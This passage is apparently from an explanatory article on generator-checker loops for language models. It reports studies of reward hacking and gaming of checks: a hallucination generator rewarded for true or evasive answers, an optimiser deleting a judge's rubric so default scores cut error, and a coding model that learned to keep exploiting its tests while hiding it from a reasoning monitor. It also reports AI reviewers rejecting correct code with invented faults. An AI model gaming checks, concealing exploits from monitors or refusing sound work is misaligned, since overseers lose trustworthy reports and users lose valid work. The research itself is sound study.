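| Imitation of real songs only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Task reward, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Task reward and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Harmony is the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity estimates the number of distinct patterns in the output. The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Repeated runs confirmed the gain in diversity, but the gain in harmony was about the size of the variation between runs. Both versions included a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which hadn't preserved diversity by itself.

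Twelve experienced musicians also played with the new system and the earlier one, and rated the new one significantly higher for how fast it adapted and how much control they felt they had. The two systems differed in more than the discriminator, including the songs used in training, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

The discriminator did not prevent every kind of gaming. The reward also included fixed penalties for invalid sequences, long silences, stopping early and repeating a chord too often. When Wu and colleagues removed these penalties and kept the discriminator, the generator exploited the remaining rewards by producing sequences that weren't valid music notation. Doubling the discriminator's weight reduced harmony to 0.456, lower than without a discriminator, because the generator then responded less to the melody.

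These results are for music, not text. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for video, where retraining a reward model prevented a collapse in quality only when they also tied the generator to matching real videos.

### A generator rewarded for fooling its checker

The music discriminator had real songs as a fixed reference. The game in *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has a less reliable one. A detector decides whether a set of documents supports an answer, and a generator writes plausible answers that the documents don't support. The game is meant to improve the detector, which trains on the generator's most deceptive answers. Both start from the same model, and the detector first learns from examples labelled by people.

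The detector judges each of the generator's answers ten times. The generator's reward is the share of those attempts in which the detector misses the hallucination, so an answer the detector catches three times out of ten earns 0.7. But an answer it never catches earns nothing, because the detector might have no way to learn from it.

The weakness is that the game labels everything the generator writes as a hallucination, even when it is true. One question is when the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy died. The chemist was William Crookes, who died in 1919. The generator is supposed to give a false answer, such as "1905". If it answers "1919" instead, the detector will usually find no fault, and the reward formula counts this as a successful deception. The true answer then enters the detector's training data labelled as false.

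Yang and colleagues found that the generator quickly learned to do this. They added two gates and rewarded an answer only if it passed at least one. An answer passed the first if it left out the correct answer given in the question dataset, and the second if it named something that appears in neither the question nor the documents. The generator then learned to evade the question or refuse to answer. Saying that Crookes was active in the mid-19th century, for example, passes the first gate because it leaves out "1919", although nothing in it is false. Suppressing this required a further penalty for evasive answers.

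| Version | Average reward | Really hallucinated | Answers kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 1.00 | 0% | 500 of 500 |
| Gates, no penalty for evasion | 0.33 | 70% | 277 of 500 |
| Gates and penalty | 0.29 | 90% | 91 of 500 |

The version with the highest reward produced nothing useful. Yang and colleagues checked only ten answers per version by hand to get the percentages in the middle column, so the difference between 70% and 90% is two answers. The difference between 0% and 90% is much harder to explain by chance.

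With the gates in place, training both models helped. On 11 detection tests, a 4-billion-parameter detector scored 82.5 before the game, 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. When Yang and colleagues froze the generator and gave the detector the same amount of training, it scored 83.3 after one round and then fell to 73.6. The fall is surprisingly large and comes from a single comparison, but it suggests that a detector needs new kinds of error to keep improving.

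People labelled the detector's first examples, and one of the gates relies on the dataset's correct answers, although Yang and colleagues describe their method as improving "without external supervision". When the gates were missing, the game could not distinguish a successful deception from a true statement.

### An optimiser that deleted the judge's instructions

Developers can also update a judge by rewriting its instructions, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report on several months of such work with contracts, compliance reviews and software. In one task, a judge rated software from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and a program kept the version whose ratings came closest to a set of reference scores.

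In an early prototype, the second model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge no longer had criteria, so it returned prose without ratings. The program that read its output then filled in a 3 for every missing rating, without reporting an error. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the placeholder as the best version. Only a human review caught the mistake.

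The error fell because the original judge was too generous. Suppose the reference scores for three programs are 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5. Its average error is 1.33. Giving every program a 3 reduces the average error to 0.67, although it does not distinguish better programs from worse ones.

The reference scores came from outside the loop and the second model couldn't alter them, but it could break the format of the judge's output, which triggered the default rating. Outside labels therefore offer little protection if the models can influence how a program compares their output with those labels.

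Outside labels can also be wrong. In a compliance task, a bug in the software that imported reviewers' decisions caused some violations to be labelled acceptable. When an agent correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, the label marked the report as a false alarm, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A single wrong label would have had little effect on a one-off evaluation, but here it affected every later review.

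A more ordinary problem is that a checker tuned on a small set of labels may do worse on a larger set. Wahi tuned the software judge on 15 collections of code until its scores exactly matched the reference scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, they matched 51.9% of the time. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54, and a model tuned to imitate them scored the rest, so the 51.9% only partly measures agreement with people.

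Wahi now uses a program with fixed rules to reject any edit that is too large or that changes the required output format, even if a language-model reviewer has approved it. The program then reruns the evaluation and reverses edits that lower the result. In about 50 rounds, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of those had passed the reviewer and then made performance worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The report is good evidence that such failures happen in working systems. It is weak evidence of how often they happen, because the test sets were small, most results come from single runs, and all the models belonged to one family.

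### Where the new labels come from

Retraining brings a checker closer to its labels, so it helps only if those labels are more accurate than the checker's current verdicts. Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the generator gives its original price as £96, which the checker accepts. If the checker labels its own training data, it labels £96 as correct, and retraining makes it more confident in that answer. If the labels come from an answer key instead, the key marks £96 as wrong, and the checker can learn that the original price was £100.

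In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a model outside the loop labelled the new outputs in every round. Labels for the discriminators in distillation and music are even simpler to get, since the developer always knows whether a text came from the teacher or a chord sequence from a real song. Retraining worked in all three cases. In the hallucination game, the labels were based on an assumption about what the generator would write, and the generator could make that assumption false. Retraining there became useful only when known answers were used to check it.

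Wang and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey of reward hacking that when a generator and checker adapt to each other without outside correction, both can settle on the same shortcut. They cite an attempt to train one model in both roles, in which the model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable checker without human preference data. DeepSeek's automatic labelling of proofs carries some of this risk for errors that its verifier never detects.

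A possible exception is *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), in which an agent writes advice to itself at each step of a task and the same advice serves as part of its reward. Training the advice along with the agent worked better than learning it beforehand, which gave unstable or short-lived gains. But the method phases this internal reward in gradually and reduces it later, so that the agent doesn't train mainly on a reward it produces itself.

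The outside source also has to measure what the developer wants. A discriminator's labels may not, since they record only who wrote a text. A checker that catches one kind of gaming also doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of gaming. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked a coding model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the monitor's verdicts became part of the reward, the model learned to keep exploiting its tests without mentioning it in the reasoning.

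Even good labels arrive late, since the checker is frozen between retrainings and the generator can exploit whatever the last set of labels missed. That delay may be one reason Wolf and colleagues still found some overoptimisation after four rounds. More frequent labelling would shorten the delay, but paying people for each round of labels is the expense that developers built the checker to avoid.

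## What it shows when no objections remain

A loop that repeats until the checker raises no objections treats the lack of objections as evidence that the work is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the checker passes sound work than faulty work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports both rates for Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewed 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the benchmark's own tests, but stronger tests and a later recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewer could run the code and write its own tests. At high effort, it accepted 33 of the 35 correct patches (94%) and 25 of the 55 wrong ones (45%).

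A pass from this reviewer therefore roughly doubles the odds that a patch is correct. Shen and colleagues found that about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. At that rate, 83% of patches are correct before review, and 91% of the patches Opus accepts are correct. If half the incoming patches were wrong, only about 68% of the accepted ones would be correct. The reviewer may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stronger tests check.

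### Why a checker falls silent

A checker may raise no objections because the work is sound or because it barely examined the work. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, every review in which the model skipped its reasoning step ended in a pass. At low effort, Opus passed 18 patches this way, and 6 of them were wrong.

A checker may also examine the work and miss a fault, or not count it as serious. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) made seven copies of one finished project, each with a different planted fault. Seven models then graded the copies. The original averaged 95%. A copy with a wrong main result in its headline averaged 92%, as did one whose tests checked nothing. Only the copy with invented data presented as downloaded scored much lower, averaging 14%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 still gave it 100%. The test was small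 and used a single project, but it included faults that would mislead a reader.

The third possibility is that the generator has learned which faults the checker misses, as Zhou's did when it trained on its own verdicts. In a team's review software, an empty list of objections may be even weaker evidence that the faults are gone. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) separates three things that such software can easily confuse: applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion, and establishing that the edit repaired the fault.

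### The arithmetic of repeated passes

An obvious response is to require each output to pass several checks, as the olympiad pipeline did with five and DeepSeek's proof search did with 64. In the earlier example, 20% of outputs are right, and each check passes 95% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones. If the checks are independent, 15.5 right outputs (20 × 0.95⁵) and fewer than 0.001 wrong ones (80 × 0.1⁵) out of every 100 produced will pass all five, so almost every output that passes is right.

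Now suppose that the checker has a blind spot, a fault that it never detects, and that 4% of wrong outputs have this fault. The checker still passes 10% of wrong outputs on any one check, but that 10% includes every output with the fault. Of the 80 wrong outputs, 3.2 have the fault and pass every time. After five checks, 15.5 right outputs and 3.2 wrong ones remain, so about 83% of the remaining outputs are right.

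| Passes required | Right, if checks are independent | Right, with the blind spot | Right outputs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 84% | 86% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 79% | 60% |

With the blind spot, nearly all the benefit comes from the second pass. Checks after the third make the result slightly worse, because they keep rejecting some right outputs and can't remove the 3.2 wrong ones. A single check gives the same figures with or without the blind spot, so a developer can't detect it from the checker's ordinary false-acceptance rate. They can detect it by repeating the check on outputs known to be wrong.

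Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, including 11 wrong ones, and no verdict changed. If each review of a wrong patch had independently had a 45% chance of accepting it, about half of those 11 verdicts would have changed. The sample is small, but it suggests that this reviewer mostly repeats its errors, so a second review from it adds little. A different kind of check, such as running the program on new inputs, is more likely to catch what the first review missed.

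### Stopping with a limit on wrong acceptances

Hegazy and colleagues propose a stopping rule that accounts for the checker's past errors. The developer sets a limit, such as 10%, on the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In a loop that ends at its first acceptance, this rate is the probability that a run accepts a wrong output.

The method assumes that each new output is wrong and measures the evidence against that assumption as the payout of a bet. It needs records of past runs with the correct verdicts. Suppose those records contain 99 wrong outputs from the same round. The method shuffles the checker's latest scores for the new output in among the scores for those 99, which makes 100 positions. A bettor who doesn't know where the new output is spreads a stake of 1 over the positions and receives 100 times the amount on the correct one. If the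 new output is wrong, its scores look like all the others, and no strategy can expect to win back more than the stake. If it is right, its scores may stand out, and a good bettor makes a profit. The payout is called an *e-value*:

e = n × L(new) / (L(new) + sum of L over the past wrong outputs)

Here n is the number of positions. L estimates how many times more likely a set of scores is for a right output than for a wrong one. If L is 25 for the new output and the L values for the other 99 add up to 100, the e-value is 100 × 25/125 = 20.

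A wrong output's e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 at most one time in 20. But a long run gives wrong outputs many chances to reach a high e-value by luck, so the method divides the permitted error among the rounds. With an error limit of 10% and 50 rounds, each round gets 0.2%, and the loop accepts an output only if its e-value is at least 1/0.002 = 500. The threshold is lower when several outputs qualify together. With 100 positions, an e-value can't exceed 100, so no single output could qualify in this example. The method therefore uses a second set of labelled runs to find how far it can lower the threshold and stay within the error limit.

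Hegazy and colleagues first tried this in a simulation where the checker gradually shifted its reward from the right target to a neighbouring one. With a 10% limit, 8.2% of runs ended in a wrong acceptance. In the protein-design test, two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina, had to build a protein around a fixed functional part. Each run had 30 rounds of eight candidates, and from the second round on, four of the eight built on the previous round's highest-scoring design. The low-compute checker scored the candidates, and AlphaFold 3 determined which designs counted as right.

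The researchers had 300 labelled runs for each generator. They replayed each run with its labels hidden, using 199 of the others to calculate e-values and the remaining 100 to set the threshold. They tried limits from 5% to 20%. With looser limits, the loop returned more designs and let through a larger share of wrong ones. That share hardly depended on whether the loop stopped after 1, 5 or 10 acceptances.

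The guarantee holds no matter how the generator adapts to the checker within a run, but only if the new run comes from the same process as the labelled ones. Changing the model or the prompt, setting harder tasks, or retraining the generator on the checker's verdicts breaks that condition. The limit is an average over all runs, including those that accept nothing. If 40 of 100 runs return a design, a 10% limit allows 10 of those 40 to be wrong.

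The records are also hard to collect. The protein test used 9,000 rounds with known verdicts for each generator. A company that runs the same loop every day could collect that many, but someone revising one college essay could not.

### When the loop stops too early

Without such records, most loops stop when the checker accepts the output. Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, tested such a loop on diagrams written in TikZ, a drawing language for scientific documents. Each of the 100 tasks asked for a change to an existing drawing, such as removing the teeth from a shark. A checker compared the old and new versions, gave a score and wrote comments. The loop ended at a perfect score or after five versions. Eight people rated the drawings, and a drawing counted as a success only if it carried out the instruction perfectly.

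The checkers accepted too many imperfect drawings. Gemini 3 Flash, checking its own edits with both the code and the images, recognised 95% of the perfect drawings at its best threshold, but 29% of the drawings it accepted were imperfect. When the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B checked its own work in the same way, 72% of the drawings it accepted were imperfect. Each wrong acceptance ended a run that might still have succeeded.

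Reux and colleagues separated the effect of stopping at the right time from the effect of good comments by building a checker that gave only a score, based on how closely a drawing resembled ones that people had already rated perfect. With Gemini as the generator, the number of perfect drawings rose from about 75 to as many as 85, and written feedback produced only a few more. Qwen began with 20 to 24 perfect drawings and reached 33 to 36 with Gemini's comments, but accurate stopping alone added only 2. Apparently a weak generator needs comments on what is wrong, while a strong one can often produce a perfect drawing without them if the loop continues.

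The score-only checker relied on known good answers, so it shows what accurate stopping could achieve, but a developer could not use it on new tasks. Some of the gain came from protecting finished drawings from further changes. Gemini lost that protection with another artificial checker, which always replied that the change had not been made. It did worse than with no revision because it kept changing drawings that were already correct.

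### When the checker always finds something

Some real checkers behave much like that one. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and faulty programs for more than 700 small tasks and asked them to judge, without running the code, whether each program met its description. On one set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it answered only yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to propose a fix as well. It accepted almost no faulty programs under any of the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct programs rose less, from 26% to 36%.

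If a reviewer rejects correct code 73% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a correct program needs nearly four reviews on average to get a pass, and the generator rewrites it after each rejection. About half of the models' reasons for rejecting correct programs were claims of faulty logic, often without an example showing the fault. Another 14% were about requirements that the description didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

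These models are old, and the Claude reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study had the opposite problem. Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of 35 correct patches at every effort level, though Haiku 5.5 rejected 7 at medium effort. The newer reviewers could also run the code, so the improvement may not come from the models alone. Needless objections still occur in practice. Lin and Liang (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, and found that the comments developers rejected were mainly false alarms, redundant or out of scope. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier work in which 60% to 70% of language models' review comments remained unresolved, though some of these may have been valid comments that developers ignored.

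Needless revision can damage good work. In Alexander's main experiment, seven models each wrote data science projects and revised them twice in response to a grader's comments. Of the 294 revisions, 26 broke a project that had run before. In one run, the grader gave a project 99% and made a single comment, about the discussion section. While addressing it, the writer corrupted two formatting commands. It spent the rest of its budget trying to repair them and never checked that the paper still compiled. The project's final score was 89%.

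In 24 of those 26 cases, the writer ran out of time or tool calls before finishing. When the writer ended the session itself, only 2 of 115 revisions of a working project broke it. The loop could therefore have avoided many of these losses by discarding the unfinished revision and returning the previous version.

Repeated revision can make writing gradually worse. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models that edit arguments to make their tone more appropriate. It reports that over 11 rounds of revision, the texts drifted towards a generic kind of appropriateness and lost fluency and some of the writer's original intent, though a checker that scored only tone would have rated every round as an improvement.

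### Choosing when to stop

The simplest way to prevent endless revision is to cap the number of rounds. The first revision usually brings most of the benefit. In Alexander's experiment, scores rose by 13 percentage points after the first round of feedback and by 5 after the second. About half of the second-round score changes, up or down, were no larger than the differences when a grader marked the same project again. Tao and colleagues had models revise their answers to multiple-choice maths questions up to five times and found that the gains stopped after the first revision. But reaching the cap doesn't show that the work is good, so a run that reaches it should not count as a pass.

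A fixed number of rounds is much riskier than a cap, because it forces the generator to revise work that may already be right. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, compared it with two other rules on school maths problems. By the earlier arithmetic of revision, in which f is the share of wrong answers fixed and b the share of right answers broken, another round helps on average only while the probability that the current answer is right is below

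f / (f + b).

The break-even point is about 95% when f is 0.42 and b is 0.02, so revising is nearly always worthwhile. It falls to 29% when f is 0.32 and b is 0.79.

The second pair of numbers comes from a stress test. The researchers altered the reviser's copy of the problem, for instance by changing "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes", while the checker saw the original. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

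| Rule | Qwen2.5-3B, accurate copy | Qwen2.5-3B, altered copy | Llama-3-8B, altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 74.0 | 70.0 | 80.3 |
| Always five rounds | 87.5 | 11.6 | 5.7 |
| Stop at the break-even point | 84.5 | 72.2 | 22.3 |
| Keep the best version | 81.0 | 74.2 | 79.3 |

Under the break-even rule, the checker gives eight verdicts on each version, and the loop combines them with estimates of the checker's error rates to calculate how likely the answer is to be right. The rule failed with Llama as the checker, which accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. Because these verdicts barely separated right answers from wrong ones, the estimated error rates were badly wrong and the loop kept revising. The last rule replaces the best version so far only if a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. It lost some of the gain where revision helped, but it never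 did much worse than keeping the first answer. Wu and colleagues chose the five-vote margin using the same data they tested it on, so it may work less well on other data. The altered copies also make revision far more harmful than it normally is.

Keeping the best version works better when the developer chooses it using a held-out check, such as a set of hidden tests. The developer then needs fresh tests to measure how good that version is, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck.

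Requiring the checker to demonstrate its objections guards against invented faults. A code reviewer might have to supply an input on which the program fails, and a fact-checker might have to quote the passage that contradicts a claim. Jin and Chen's results suggest that asking for an explanation is not enough, since doing so often made false rejections more common. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the reviewer's "fix" against tests to determine whether the objection was real. But some real faults, such as a weak argument in an essay, are hard to demonstrate, and a checker under this rule may stop reporting them. The rule also does not help with faults that the checker never notices.

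Only a check from outside the loop can measure the faults that the checker misses. People can examine a random sample of accepted outputs without passing their findings to the generator. If they examine 60 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all accepted outputs have faults they would recognise. If 9% of accepted patches were wrong, as in the Django example, a sample of 60 would contain about five wrong patches. The estimate applies only to the generator and tasks that produced the sample, so a developer has to draw a new sample whenever either changes.
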